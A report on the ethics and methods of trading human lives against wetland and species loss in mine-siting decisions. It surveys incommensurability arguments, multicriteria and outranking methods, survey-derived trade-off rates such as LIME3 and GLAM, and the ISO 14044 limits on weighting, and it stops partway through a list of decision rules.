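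Even better surveys would not measure what a place means to the people who live there. The villagers may have buried their dead beside the marsh or mark the start of spring by the arrival of a particular bird. If the company created an equally large marsh with the same species 50 kilometres away, every measure of area, rarity and function could return to its old value, but the villagers would still have lost their marsh. The planner would know what that marsh meant to them only if somebody had asked.

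## Deciding whether one scale can hold both losses

On the figures used so far, the dam above the village would cause 0.2 expected deaths, and burying the wetland would cost 2,000 biodiversity hectare-years. Those two numbers don't show which loss is worse. Many people would add that nothing could show it, because lives and wetlands are "incommensurable". They may mean any of three things:

- No unit measures both losses, so nobody can state how many hectare-years are as bad as a death.
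- Neither loss is worse than the other, and they are not equally bad either.
- Trading one for the other is wrong, even if one of them is clearly worse.

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) uses "incommensurable" to mean lacking a common unit. This report does the same, though other philosophers use the word for options that nobody can rank. Losses without a common unit can still be ranked. For example, a villager's death is worse than the loss of one reed. But without a common unit, there is no rate for converting hectares into deaths, so a planner might be able to rank the two sites but could not add each site's losses into a single total.

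People can compare one loss with another even when what was lost can't be replaced. Kenter, Carmenta and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a relational biodiversity economics*, describe nature's intrinsic value, and its value as part of people's relationships with a place, as non-substitutable, so one woodland can't simply make up for the loss of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of someone who prefers vanilla ice cream and chooses two scoops of it over one of chocolate, but may still miss the chocolate. Similarly, villagers could be right both to give up their marsh for a safer dam and to grieve for the marsh.

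The idea that some trades are wrong in themselves owes much to the philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined someone being offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month, an offer that would make most people indignant. Raz thought that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. Chang, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, separates the question of whether a good friend must refuse such a deal from the question of whether friendship and money are comparable. People who would never sell a friendship will often give up money to keep one, which suggests that they rank friendship far higher. A mining company that calls a villager's life priceless and then pays for a stronger dam has likewise ranked the life above the money.

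### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that some options really have no order uses a small improvement to one of them. Suppose a mine can either bury a large marsh or spare it and accept that one worker will die. The marsh is so rich in rare species that a careful planner cannot call either outcome better.

1. Saving the worker is neither better nor worse than saving the marsh.
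2. Saving the worker and one hectare of reeds is better than saving the worker alone.
3. Saving the worker and the hectare is still not better than saving the marsh.
4. If saving the worker and saving the marsh were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So they are not equally good, and neither is better.

If the two losses were equally bad, a small addition to one would make it the worse loss. The extra hectare does not do this, so the losses are not equal. Raz made the same argument about a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where a slightly better legal career is still not better than the musical one. Someone who thinks that a human life outweighs any marsh will reject the argument's first premise.

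A less drastic objection is that one outcome is better, or the two are exactly equal, and the planner doesn't know which. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, answers with the example of a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. A drinker can judge that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She hasn't missed any fact about her own taste. This reply works for drinks but helps less at the mine, because nobody has the authority over a marsh's value that a drinker has over her own taste, and much of what lives in the marsh may be unknown.

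Chang therefore has a second version, which does not depend on judging any particular pair. It uses a row of marshes, each a square metre larger than the last. Saving the smallest, a puddle, is clearly worse than saving the worker, and saving the largest, a vast delta, is better. It is hard to believe that a single square metre could turn the worse outcome into the better one, so somewhere in the row there must be a marsh that is neither better nor worse to save than the worker. Saving that marsh can't be exactly as good as saving the worker either, because then a marsh half a square metre smaller would be worse to save and one half a square metre larger would be better, and a single square metre would again make the difference.

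Anyone who believes in an exact trade-off rate will deny the starting intuition. At a rate of 10,000 hectare-years per death, some square metre does change which loss is worse, just as some penny takes a shopper over budget. So the argument makes exact rates look odd but doesn't refute them.

### Vague, or on a par

"Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does. One more hair does not settle whether a thinning man is bald. If "better" works the same way, it would be neither true nor false that saving the marsh is better, and the comparison would still be borderline with the extra hectare. Broome defends this view in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. Other philosophers found many counterexamples to a principle behind one of his earlier arguments for it, but Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, argues that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of such comparisons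 without that principle.

Chang objects that people settle borderline cases and hard comparisons differently. If someone had to sort a borderline man into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile, and nothing depended on the choice, flipping a coin would be fine. Two sorters who disagreed would have nothing to argue about. But if they disagreed about whether keeping a promise was morally better than making many people happy, each could give reasons, and a coin flip wouldn't settle the question. Chang argues that high stakes don't explain this difference, because it remains in trivial cases, such as which of two china patterns is prettier. That seems a good reply, though as Chang admits, it leaves open whether evaluative words have their own kind of vagueness.

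She proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". To show that such options are still comparable, she compares Mozart's creativity with that of a sculptor she calls Talentlessi, who is plainly worse. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. No single step in the series seems able to make the comparison with Mozart impossible. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither is more creative and they are not equally creative.

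The marsh fits this pattern less neatly, because the argument requires each step to change only the amount of something already present, and marshes have thresholds. Herons stop breeding when a marsh falls below a certain size, so one small step may bring in a new kind of value. Chang allows for such cases and needs only some series without them. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects to the reasoning itself, arguing that "comparable" is vague and that reasoning by small steps relies on this vagueness, as in the old puzzle where someone removes grains from a heap until one is left.

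Other philosophers deny that anything is incomparable. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) argue that ordinary comparative words, including "better", require one of any two items to be at least as good as the other, provided the word applies to both. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to one set of their arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*, so the dispute is still open. A planner does not have to wait for it to be settled, because whether the cause is ignorance, vagueness or parity, there can be pairs of sites that nobody can rank with confidence, even after a small improvement to one of them. Recording such a pair as a tie in software is a mistake, because a difference of one hectare of reeds would then decide whether a worker dies.

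### Does every choice imply a rate?

Economists often answer all this by pointing out that people choose anyway. A company that buries the wetland to protect the village has treated the lives as worth more, so on this view it has a trade-off rate and is merely declining to publish it. Simple division shows how much of this is right:

implied bound on the rate = biodiversity hectare-years at stake ÷ expected deaths at stake

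The table applies the formula to three imaginary decisions by one company.

| Decision | Hectare-years at stake | Expected deaths at stake | The company protects | One death counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailings site | 2,000 | 0.2 | People | At least 10,000 hectare-years |
| Flood bank | 3,000 | 0.1 | Wetland | At most 30,000 hectare-years |
| Safer haul road | 400 | 0.1 | Wetland | At most 4,000 hectare-years |

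A single choice only sets a bound on the rate. The tailings decision, for example, fits a rate of 10,000 or of ten million. Adding the flood bank decision narrows the range to between 10,000 and 30,000. The haul road decision requires a rate outside that range, so no single rate fits all three choices.

That inconsistency can be wasteful even if lives and wetlands have no common unit. Suppose the company makes the haul-road choice at two mines. Across those two choices and the tailings decision, it loses 2,000 hectare-years and accepts 0.2 expected deaths. If it reversed all three, expected deaths would still be 0.2, but it would lose only 800 hectare-years. When decisions are many and small, a company that avoids all such waste will choose more or less as if it had a rate. But many rates would avoid the waste equally well, so consistency alone does not determine which is right.

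The company may also have had a reason that the table leaves out. It may have considered that the drivers endangered by the haul road accepted the risk, while the villagers endangered by the dam did not. Or the valley may have been cheaper. We can infer a bound from a choice only if the two losses in the formula decided it. And someone can choose a career in law over one in music without thinking that law is better, so a choice between options that have no order does not show that the chooser ranked them.

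The remaining part of the economists' argument is a good case for openness. Outsiders can calculate the bounds once the dam is built, but if the company publishes them beforehand, the villagers can object while it still matters.

### Ranking without a common unit

Ecological economists have tried to do without a rate. In *Weak comparability of values as a foundation for ecological economics*, Martinez-Alier, Munda and O'Neill (1998) distinguish strong comparability, in which a single comparative term ranks every option, from weak comparability, in which values conflict irreducibly but people can still choose rationally by using practical judgement. They defend weak comparability, partly because they argue that "good" usually needs a noun. A good economist may be a bad person, and a place can be a good marsh and a poor site for a dam without having any overall goodness.

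Their main historical example comes from the philosopher Otto Neurath. In 1919 he compared two factories with the same output. One used 200 workers and 100 tons of coal, the other 300 workers and 40 tons. Market prices could be used to rank the factories, but Neurath thought the right choice depended on whether later generations would have other energy or would freeze for lack of coal, and he saw no unit that could measure all of this. The economist Ludwig von Mises replied that without prices there could be no economic calculation.

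Martinez-Alier and his colleagues propose replacing a single total with a table that scores each option on each criterion in that criterion's own unit. The table below adds an old quarry to the mine's two sites.

| Criterion | Above the village | Wetland valley | Old quarry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths if the dam fails | 0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Hectare-years lost | 100 | 2,000 | 300 |
| Families moved | 0 | 0 | 30 |

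A non-compensatory method takes into account which criteria favour an option but not by how much, so a large gain on one criterion cannot offset a loss on another. In the simplest version, one site beats another if it is better on more criteria. The village site and the valley site each beat the quarry by two criteria to one, and they tie with each other. This result is strange because the quarry avoids three-quarters of the deaths at the village site and most of the damage in the valley.

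Martinez-Alier and colleagues would add a veto threshold, which stops one option from beating another if it is far worse on any criterion. Suppose the planner sets the thresholds at 0.1 expected deaths and 1,000 hectare-years. The village site is worse than the quarry by 0.15 deaths, and the valley is worse by 1,700 hectare-years, so neither can now beat the quarry. No site beats any other, and people have to decide. Martinez-Alier and colleagues would accept this result, because they distrust algorithmic solutions and want the method to structure a public discussion.

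Critics object that every such method ultimately needs trade-offs. Martinez-Alier and colleagues concede this for methods that compute a utility score but deny it for non-compensatory ones. Their distinction holds, but non-compensatory methods still require judgements about importance. If an ecologist split the hectare-years into separate criteria for birds, frogs and plants, the village site would beat the valley by three criteria to one, although nothing in either place had changed. Somebody also has to choose the thresholds.

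The method also has little information to use when only two criteria matter. Each site is then better on one of them, and this pattern is the same whether the choice is between one reed and 200 villagers or between a whole delta and a sprained ankle. Without a veto, the method must either favour the same criterion every time or leave the sites unranked. In a direct conflict between lives and nature, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the thresholds.

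### Taboo trade-offs

Many people refuse such comparisons outright. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) asked participants to judge a hospital director who could pay for a five-year-old boy's liver transplant or spend the $1 million on the hospital's other needs. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, because it sets something sacred against something ordinary. Other participants read about a tragic trade-off, in which the director could save only one of two sick boys. The researchers also varied what the director chose and whether he decided quickly or after long thought.

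Participants condemned the director who kept the money. They also thought worse of one who saved the boy after long thought than of one who saved him at once. In the tragic case, long thought improved their opinion of the director. A planner that converts a wetland to dollars and then compares it with a villager's life may therefore look monstrous even if it protects the villager, particularly since software records its calculation. Someone who holds both the wetland and the life sacred would probably see the same choice as tragic and want the planner to deliberate at length.

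The psychologist Jonathan Baron studies "protected values", which people say they would not give up for any benefit. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) asked people about acts such as driving species extinct by destroying natural forests. Respondents could call an act acceptable, acceptable for a large enough benefit, or unacceptable whatever the benefit. Those who gave the last answer often treated a small violation as no less wrong than a large one.

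In another experiment, Ritov and Baron (1999) described a dam that threatened 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 other species downstream. People with protected values were more reluctant to cause the smaller loss to prevent the larger one. Bartels and Medin (2007) tested such choices with two methods and found the same result with one. With the other, which drew more attention to the outcomes, people with protected values responded to the numbers more than others did. Baron and Leshner (2000) found that fewer people kept to an absolute refusal after trying to think of a benefit large enough to justify the act.

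So these refusals are poor evidence that lives and wetlands are incomparable. An absolute value should not weaken because somebody spent a minute thinking of exceptions. The participants' anger at the director doesn't suggest incomparability either, since they had no doubt that the boy mattered more than the money. Refusals are better evidence that people find some trades wrong, or suspect whoever proposes them. When the Uwa people of Colombia declared their land sacred to keep oil companies out, an economist would have misunderstood them by recording an infinite price or by continuing to raise the offer.

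### What each position lets a machine do

A planner may add human deaths and environmental harm together only if they share a unit, at least roughly. If a true exchange rate between them exists but nobody knows it, the planner can add them up at several rates and see whether the answer changes.

If the losses share no unit but can still be ordered, the planner can rank the sites. It can always discard a site that is worse than another on every count, and it can apply any ordering people have given it. When nobody can rank the options, the economist Amartya Sen's standard allows the planner to choose any option as long as no other is better. Chang accepts such a choice between options that are on a par, but not between options that are incomparable.

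Software that replans every few months can end up with a worse plan if it chooses freely among unranked options. It might select a strong dam above the village in spring, then switch in summer to a valley design that is neither better nor worse. In autumn it might return to the village site, but with a slightly weaker dam. Each step was permissible, yet the villagers are less safe than they were in spring. Broome's remedy for people is to treat choosing one option over another as also ruling out inferior versions of the rejected option. Software can do the same if it stores its past decisions and needs a person's approval to reverse them.

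If some trades are wrong in themselves, the planner has to rule out the options that involve them before it compares the rest. At the mine, this could exclude both sites, in which case the planner should report that it has no permitted option and request a third site.

Software can refer a hard choice to people only if it detects that the choice is hard. A system that only compares weighted totals will never detect this, because one total is always greater than, smaller than or equal to the other. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports Chang's complaint that designers adjust weights until the results look acceptable and so miss hard choices altogether. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a research project she now leads on redesigning how AI systems handle hard choices.

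A simpler safeguard is to give the planner the full range of rates that the responsible people would accept. If they would accept anything from 1,000 to 5,000 hectare-years per death, the village site is preferred at every rate in the range. If their range runs from 5,000 to 50,000, the preferred site changes at 10,000, and the planner should hand over the decision along with that number.

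## Setting a trade-off rate between life-years and nature

A planner that compares human lives with wetlands needs a trade-off rate between them. Some researchers calculate a rate from what people earn and spend, while others ask people to choose between hypothetical futures. The resulting rates differ enormously, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers framed the question.

### Rates and importance weights

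Unlike an importance weight, a trade-off rate has units, such as 50 hectare-years per life-year. If a mining company's board gives health 60% of the weight and ecosystems 40%, nobody can tell whether it would accept one sprained ankle to save a river delta, because the board has not said how much health it is weighing against how much nature.

The weights yield a rate only when somebody attaches amounts to them:

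hectare-years per life-year = (health weight ÷ reference life-years) ÷ (ecosystem weight ÷ reference hectare-years)

Suppose the board was thinking of a year's losses at its mines, which were 30 life-years and 600 hectare-years. Each life-year then gets 60 ÷ 30 = 2 points and each hectare-year gets 40 ÷ 600 = 0.067 points, so a life-year counts as much as 30 hectare-years. If the board had pictured 60 life-years instead, the same percentages would make a life-year count as much as 15 hectare-years.

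Pricing both losses in money always produces a trade-off rate, because each price is for a unit of loss. "Distance-to-target" methods, which weight each kind of harm by how far a country is from its policy goal, produce only importance weights, not a rate. When people assign importance weights, their answers also depend on how the categories are divided. If a questionnaire splits "nature" into "wetlands" and "forests", the two together usually get more weight than "nature" would have alone.

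### A rate from income and spending

A rate in exactly these units comes from Weidema (2009), in *Using the budget constraint to monetarise impact assessment results*. Bo Weidema, a Danish specialist in life cycle assessment, priced a QALY and a biodiversity hectare-year in euros and compared the two. The price of a QALY rests on an argument about income:

1. On average, people cannot pay more for an extra year of life than they earn in a year.
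2. A QALY is a year at full wellbeing, so the relevant income is what an average person could produce in such a year.
3. That potential income is about €74,000, with a range of €62,000 to €84,000.
4. A QALY is therefore worth about €74,000.

The first step only sets a ceiling. *Impact assessment with option of full monetarisation*, from Weidema's own firm, 2.-0 LCA consultants, describes income as an upper limit. Using that ceiling as the value requires evidence that people would pay that much. Weidema pointed to ExternE, a European project on the hidden costs of energy, which had estimated willingness to pay at €74,627. This is close to the ceiling, but other studies had different results, which Weidema attributed to biases in their methods.

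Weidema later dropped the argument, objecting in *Relative importance of sustainability impact pathways* (2022) that it implied a 10% rise in income could make up for a 10% loss of wellbeing. Income explains only about a quarter of the differences in life satisfaction between countries, so he multiplied potential income by four and arrived at $388,000 per QALY. This method is hardly safer, because a factor can explain a quarter of the differences without making up a quarter of the value. If every country had the same income, income would explain none of the differences, and by this reasoning a year of life would be infinitely valuable.

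The price of nature has a weaker basis. Weidema found only one suitable survey, so he suggested a "temporary proxy" of €1,400 per hectare-year, with a range of €350 to €3,500. According to Enviweb's *New impact assessment method monetarises ecosystem damage*, he considered several possible exchange rates and compared their average with what developed countries spend on environmental protection, about 2% of GDP or €1,500 per person a year. But much of that money pays for sewage works and clean air, which people want for their own health. Spending on protection also doesn't measure how bad the remaining losses are, since a country could spend nothing and still have valuable marshes to lose.

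Dividing €74,000 by €1,400 gives about 53 hectare-years per life-year (Weidema's abstract has 52). Using the ends of the two ranges gives rates from 18 to 240. At the central rate, the death of someone with 40 years left counts as much as the loss of about 2,100 hectare-years. If a planner multiplied the value of the QALY by four, as Weidema's later reasoning suggests, and kept the price of nature the same, the rate would rise to about 210 without any new evidence about nature.

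Even with the prices fixed, the total depends heavily on how analysts measure the damage. In *Comparing three life cycle impact assessment methods from an endpoint perspective*, Weidema (2014) applied one set of prices to three ways of measuring environmental damage and got totals of 30%, 28% and 165% of GDP.

The Swedish EPS method starts from a duty to later generations. *EPS weighting factors* (Steen and Rydberg, 2020) treats any loss of natural capital as a debt, equal to the cost of restoring it or to a compensation that people accept for it. This avoids tying nature's price to present spending, but restoration cost is a poor measure of how bad a loss is, since some valuable marshes cost little to restore. An extinct frog cannot be restored at any cost, so for extinctions the method has to rely on compensation, which later generations cannot yet agree to.

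### Life-years per extinction

2.-0 LCA consultants reviewed the ways of pricing environmental harm and judged choice surveys best suited to most kinds of harm that have no market price. In these surveys, people choose between bundles of outcomes. Researchers then use a statistical model to estimate, from many choices, how much of one outcome people would give up for another.

The largest survey to put a price on both lives and species comes from LIME3, a Japanese life cycle method. Murakami, Itsubo and colleagues (2017), in *Development of weighting factors for G20 countries. Part 2*, collected about 6,400 responses in the 19 countries of the G20. Each respondent chose eight times among three policies. Two policies would reduce environmental losses for an extra yearly tax, and the third would change nothing. The losses were 4 days of healthy life per person a year, $60 worth of natural resources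 per person, 100 species a year and 20 billion tons of plant growth.

Weighted by population, the answers came to $23,000 per life-year and $11 billion per species. The ratio is about 478,300 life-years per extinction, which Weidema adopted in 2022 in place of his own proxy. Taken literally, this rate makes losing one species as bad as the deaths of about 12,000 people who each had 40 years left.

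No respondent explicitly agreed to that. Spread over the world's 1.8 billion households, $11 billion is about $6 each. Preventing everyone on Earth from losing one healthy day was worth about $250 to a household. Respondents therefore accepted that a day of health for everyone counts as much as some 40 extinctions. That is the same rate, but it sounds far more reasonable because the human loss is spread so thinly that nobody dies of it. Someone who thinks a death is worse than the loss of the same number of life-years spread across billions of people has a good reason not to use the LIME3 rate for a dam.

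The size of the losses described to respondents probably affected the result too. An earlier Japanese survey, LIME2, described the loss of one species a year in Japan, and the answers implied a value of $240 billion per species. LIME3 described the loss of 100 species a year worldwide, and its Japanese respondents' answers implied $4.1 billion per species. The value respondents put on health fell by only a quarter between the two surveys. People may well care more about species at home, but a sixtyfold gap suggests that many respondents valued "fewer extinctions" without accounting for how many.

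A planner that borrows such a rate has to take the value of a life-year and the value of a species from the same source. The US value of $9.24 million per statistical life comes to $231,000 for each of 40 remaining years, ten times the LIME3 figure. If a programmer combined it with LIME3's $11 billion per species, an extinction would count as 47,600 life-years instead of 478,300. Weidema's 2022 accounts contain a similar error, but one that gives species too much weight. They count each life-year lost to ill health as only 0.3 of a QALY, because health is just one part of wellbeing, but they enter the survey's life-years per species as full QALYs. As a result, a species weighs more than three times as much against ill health as the respondents' answers implied.

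### The GLAM survey

GLAM, the method with the global extinction scores, needed its own weights, so its researchers surveyed people around the world between February and April 2023. They asked about human health, ecosystem quality, and natural resources together with ecosystem services.

Each respondent saw nine sets of three scenarios and picked one from each set. One scenario was always the present state of the world, which the researchers described by three yearly losses:

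- Either 19 or 55 days of healthy life lost per person.
- 12% of land species at risk of extinction, counting mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and vascular plants.
- A loss of resources and ecosystem services worth 7.5% of average income in countries like the respondent's own.

In the other two scenarios, each loss could range from zero to double its present level. The two figures for health came from different estimates of the burden of disease, and the researchers used both to test whether the figure shown affected the answers.

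In all, 3,198 people completed at least one choice. Interviewers visited households in Uganda, Burkina Faso and parts of Turkey, a survey company recruited people in Tokyo, Shanghai and Mumbai, and the researchers found the rest through their own contacts. The overall weights were 0.42 for health, 0.31 for ecosystems and 0.26 for resources and services. The rich and the poor ranked health and ecosystems differently:

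| Countries | Respondents | Health | Ecosystems |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 795 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Upper-middle income | 950 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Lower-middle income | 513 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Low income | 940 | 0.54 | 0.24 |

Low-income countries made up 29% of the sample but have 9% of the world's people. Correcting for this lowers the overall weight given to health to 0.37.

The high weight that poor respondents gave to health is fairly reliable, since it appeared with both health figures and their interviews were the most careful part of the survey. The preference for ecosystems among rich respondents is less reliable. Ecosystems led by 0.14 with a health figure of 19 days but by only 0.01 with 55 days, and a second method of calculation put health ahead. The sample is also clearly skewed. People with doctorates made up 7.5% of it, compared with about 1% of the population in the OECD's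 mostly rich member countries, and people who know researchers in life cycle assessment probably care more than most about ecosystems.

### From GLAM's weights to a rate

The trade-off rate comes from the second method of calculation. This method assumes that each person measures the three losses as percentages of their present levels, multiplies each by a weight, and prefers the scenario with the smallest total. For every respondent who finished all nine choices, the researchers looked for the weights that best fitted those choices, then averaged the weights across respondents. Among people who saw 55 days, the average weights were 0.43 for health and 0.31 for ecosystems.

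1. One percentage point of species at risk is a twelfth of the present level, so it carries 0.31 ÷ 12 = 0.0258.
2. One healthy day lost per person carries 0.43 ÷ 55 = 0.0078.
3. A percentage point of species therefore counts as much as 0.0258 ÷ 0.0078 = 3.3 days per person.
4. For 8 billion people, 3.3 days each is about 72 million life-years.

Among people who saw 19 days, the weights were 0.39 and 0.34. The same steps give a trade-off of 1.4 days of life per person, or about 30 million life-years in total, for keeping one more percent of land species out of danger for a year.

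Changing the number of days in the questionnaire more than doubles the value of species in life-years. If respondents had held a firm view on how to trade days of health against species, those who saw 55 days should have given health a much larger share, because each percent of the loss then stood for 2.9 times as many days. The ratio of the health weight to the ecosystem weight should have risen from 1.15 to about 3.3, but it rose only to 1.39. Most people seem to have judged "half as much illness" the same way regardless of how many days it meant. The calculation adds a smaller distortion, because where several sets of weights fitted someone's choices equally well, the researchers took the most even set, which pulls the averages towards a third each.

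The weights in the table above, and the overall 0.42 and 0.31, come from a different calculation and cannot serve as a rate at all. There the researchers estimated a coefficient for each loss, which measures how strongly an increase in it puts people off a scenario. The ratio of two coefficients is a trade-off rate. But the researchers then raised the mathematical constant *e* to the power of each coefficient's size before scaling the results to add up to one:

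weight = e^(size of coefficient) ÷ sum of the same term for all three losses

This step destroys the ratio. Here are two imaginary populations:

| | Health | Ecosystems | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients, first population | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Coefficients, second population | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Weights, both populations | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

People in the first population value health twice as much as ecosystems and don't value resources at all. People in the second value health only 15% more than ecosystems, and value resources nearly as much. Both populations get the same weights, which are close to GLAM's own, so resources get 0.24 even in the population where nobody cares about them. The trade-off therefore can't be recovered from the weights alone. GLAM's researchers nevertheless recommend these weights over the others, and in their worked example they multiply the damage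 from a tin of tuna by them. A planner that did the same would apply a rate that no respondent expressed.

### How far apart are the rates?

The rates use different units for nature, so comparing them requires rough assumptions. GLAM covers groups with about 400,000 species in total, so one percentage point is about 4,000 species. Its rate is then 7,500 to 18,000 life-years for each species at risk for a year. LIME3's rate for a permanent extinction equals 27 to 64 years of risk to one species at GLAM's rate, so the two surveys roughly agree.

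Weidema's original rate is much less favourable to nature. Removing all species from 1% of the world's roughly 13 billion hectares of ice-free land for a year would be a loss of 130 million hectare-years, or 2.5 million life-years at 53 hectare-years per life-year. GLAM's respondents treated putting 1% of species at risk as equivalent to 12 to 29 times as many life-years. Part of the gap is justified, since species can return to a bare patch from nearby land, but not after they have died out worldwide. The rest may reflect the difference between what people pay for environmental protection and what they choose in a questionnaire, where choices are free.

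### Choices between human and animal lives

None of these rates is much use to people who care about individual animals. Psychologists have asked about animals more directly, usually by describing an emergency in which someone can save either people or animals.

In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021), Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked American adults and children aged five to nine whom they would save from a sinking boat. Nearly all the adults chose to save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many children valued a dog's life as much as a person's, and most children chose to save ten pigs over one human. The adults' answers set only a lower bound on how many pigs they think a person is worth.

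If we use Rethink Priorities' median welfare range for pigs, 0.515, and assume that a pig loses 15 years and a person 40, one human death takes away about as much welfare as five pig deaths. On those numbers, adults who let 100 pigs drown to save one person are not choosing by total welfare. Singer would call that a prejudice in favour of their own species, while a defender of the adults could reject the hedonism that the welfare ranges assume. The children's answers can support either side. They may be evidence that adults learn the preference from their culture, or that adults understand more about what a human life contains.

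*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, gathered about 40 million decisions from volunteers in 233 countries and territories on whom a driverless car should spare. Sparing humans over animals, which were all cats and dogs, was among the three strongest preferences, although it was much weaker in a group of countries that included much of Latin America. When Topolski and colleagues (2013) asked 573 people whom they would save from a runaway bus, about 40% chose their own pet over a foreign tourist. Presumably few of them would have chosen a stranger's pet, so their answers reflect attachment as well as the value they place on a dog. These studies offer little guidance for a locust-spraying robot, because no participant had to choose between a person and a field of bees.

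### Whose answers set the rate

One objection to all these surveys is that only humans answer them. If frogs have moral standing, a poll of people has roughly as little authority over how frogs should be treated as a poll of men had over women's rights. The usual reply is that someone has to decide for those who cannot speak, as parents do for infants. But parents are supposed to consider what is good for the child, while the surveys ask people what they themselves prefer. People who think value depends on what humans care about can still accept the surveys as they stand, but those who think a frog's good matters regardless of human opinion should treat them as evidence of what the public will tolerate.

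LIME3 excluded respondents who always chose the policy with no extra tax and gave religion or distrust of the information as the reason. This is standard practice, because such answers do not reveal a price. The published rate therefore comes from people willing to trade, and leaves out at least some who thought the trade itself was wrong.

Rates also vary with a country's income. In LIME3, a species counted as much as about 850,000 life-years in developed countries and 480,000 in emerging ones. If a company used weights from rich countries to plan a mine in Burkina Faso, it would put villagers in danger to protect a marsh because people in Tokyo value marshes. If it used local weights, it would have a reason to put its most destructive mines in the poorest countries, where nature would count for least.

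One reply is that rich and poor people may have the same values but live in different circumstances. Someone who has already lost relatives to dirty air or bad water has more to gain from better health, which is how Murakami and colleagues explain the high value of health in emerging countries. A worldwide average would then fit neither group. For a dam above a village, the villagers' answers seem the most relevant, at least for the human side of the rate. It is much less clear that they alone should decide how much weight to give a species that lives nowhere else.

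### When nature becomes scarcer

A fixed rate also ignores changes in the value of nature over time. The economist Moritz Drupp and colleagues propose that governments gradually raise the value they assign to ecosystem services, according to the University of Exeter. Incomes will probably grow by about 2% a year, and richer people pay more for nature. Species are also disappearing, and nature becomes more valuable as it gets scarcer. Accounting for income growth raises the present value of ecosystem services by more than 130%, and also accounting for the decline of endangered species brings the increase to more than 180%.

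Only the scarcity part of the increase should change the trade-off rate. On Weidema's income argument, the value of a life-year must grow with income too, so income growth cancels out of the ratio. The scarcity part is 280 ÷ 230, or about 1.22, which lowers the rate from 53 hectare-years per life-year to about 43. Applying the whole increase to his €1,400 would wrongly lower it to about 19.

GLAM's data give some support to a scarcity adjustment. When the researchers' analysis allowed for people valuing losses and gains differently, people gave more weight to a further increase in the number of species at risk than to an equal reduction. There was no clear difference for health. But a planner should check whether its measure of ecological loss already includes scarcity. The global extinction scores already give threatened species extra weight, so a planner that used them and also gave ecological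 losses more weight for scarcity could count scarcity twice.

### Why ISO 14044 keeps weighted scores out of public comparisons

ISO 14044, the main international standard for life cycle assessment, allows analysts to weight their results, but not in studies that support a public claim that a product is environmentally better than a competitor's, or as good. This is because weights express values. Two analysts can agree on every measurement and still rank the products differently, and no further measurement would show which is right.

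Suppose that producing a batch of copper causes the loss of 1 life-year and 100 hectare-years of nature at one company, and 2 life-years and 40 hectare-years at another. The second company's copper causes the loss of 1 more life-year but 60 fewer hectare-years. If a life-year is worth 53 hectare-years, the second company's copper is better. If nature is valued at €350 per hectare-year, the low end of Weidema's range, a life-year is worth 211 hectare-years and the first company's copper is better. Each company could choose the rate that favors its own copper and advertise the result as scientific.

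A later ISO specification (2022) gives guidance on weighting and single scores but doesn't recommend one method over another, because all of them depend on value choices. Critics of the ban can fairly reply that leaving out the weights does not remove the value choices, since a buyer who sees two separate columns still has to weigh them and may treat them as equal without noticing.

The ban does not cover a mining company choosing between two sites, since it is not making a public claim about competing products. But the villagers would have the same grounds for complaint if the company showed them only a single score. The company can avoid this by publishing the life-years and hectare-years separately, along with the rate it used, so that anyone who prefers another rate can recalculate the score.

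## Choosing a decision rule

Even after publishing a rate, the company still has to say how its planner should use it. One decision rule is to add up the converted losses. Others ignore the rate or apply it only after ruling out certain sites. Given the same forecasts, different rules can lead the planner to put the waste in different places.

### Four rules applied to three sites

The table covers the three sites considered earlier and adds the yearly risk to the most exposed person, assuming each dam lasts 50 years. It leaves out carbon emissions and the 30 families the quarry would displace, to keep the example small.

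| Site | Expected deaths | Highest yearly risk to one person | Hectare-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the village | 0.2 | 1 in 50,000 | 100 |
| Wetland valley | 0 | None | 2,000 |
| Old quarry | 0.05 | 1 in 500,000 | 300 |

Under a weighted sum, the planner converts deaths into hectare-years and picks the site with the smallest total:

total loss = expected deaths × trade-off rate + hectare-years lost

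At 1,000 hectare-years per death, near the low end of the range that Weidema's original figures imply, the village site scores 300, the quarry 350 and the valley 2,000. The waste therefore goes above the village, the site with the smallest total. The quarry has the smallest total at rates between about 1,333 and 34,000, and the valley does at higher rates.

Under lexical priority for human life, the planner picks the site with the fewest expected deaths and uses hectare-years only to break ties. It therefore picks the valley, and would still do so if the valley's loss were 2 million hectare-years instead of 2,000.

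Under another rule, the planner first discards every site that breaks a limit, then applies the weighted sum to the rest. Suppose nobody's yearly risk from the dam may exceed 1 in 100,000, and no site may destroy the only population of a species. The village site exceeds the risk limit. If the valley's species also live elsewhere, the valley and the quarry remain, and the planner chooses the quarry, which scores 350 against the valley's 2,000.

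Outranking methods, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy developed from the 1960s, refine the non-compensatory comparison described earlier. A simple version has four steps:

1. Give each measure a share of importance, say 60% for deaths and 40% for hectare-years.
2. Treat small differences as ties, here up to 0.05 expected deaths or 250 hectare-years.
3. Let one site outrank another if it is at least as good on measures that carry more than half of the importance.
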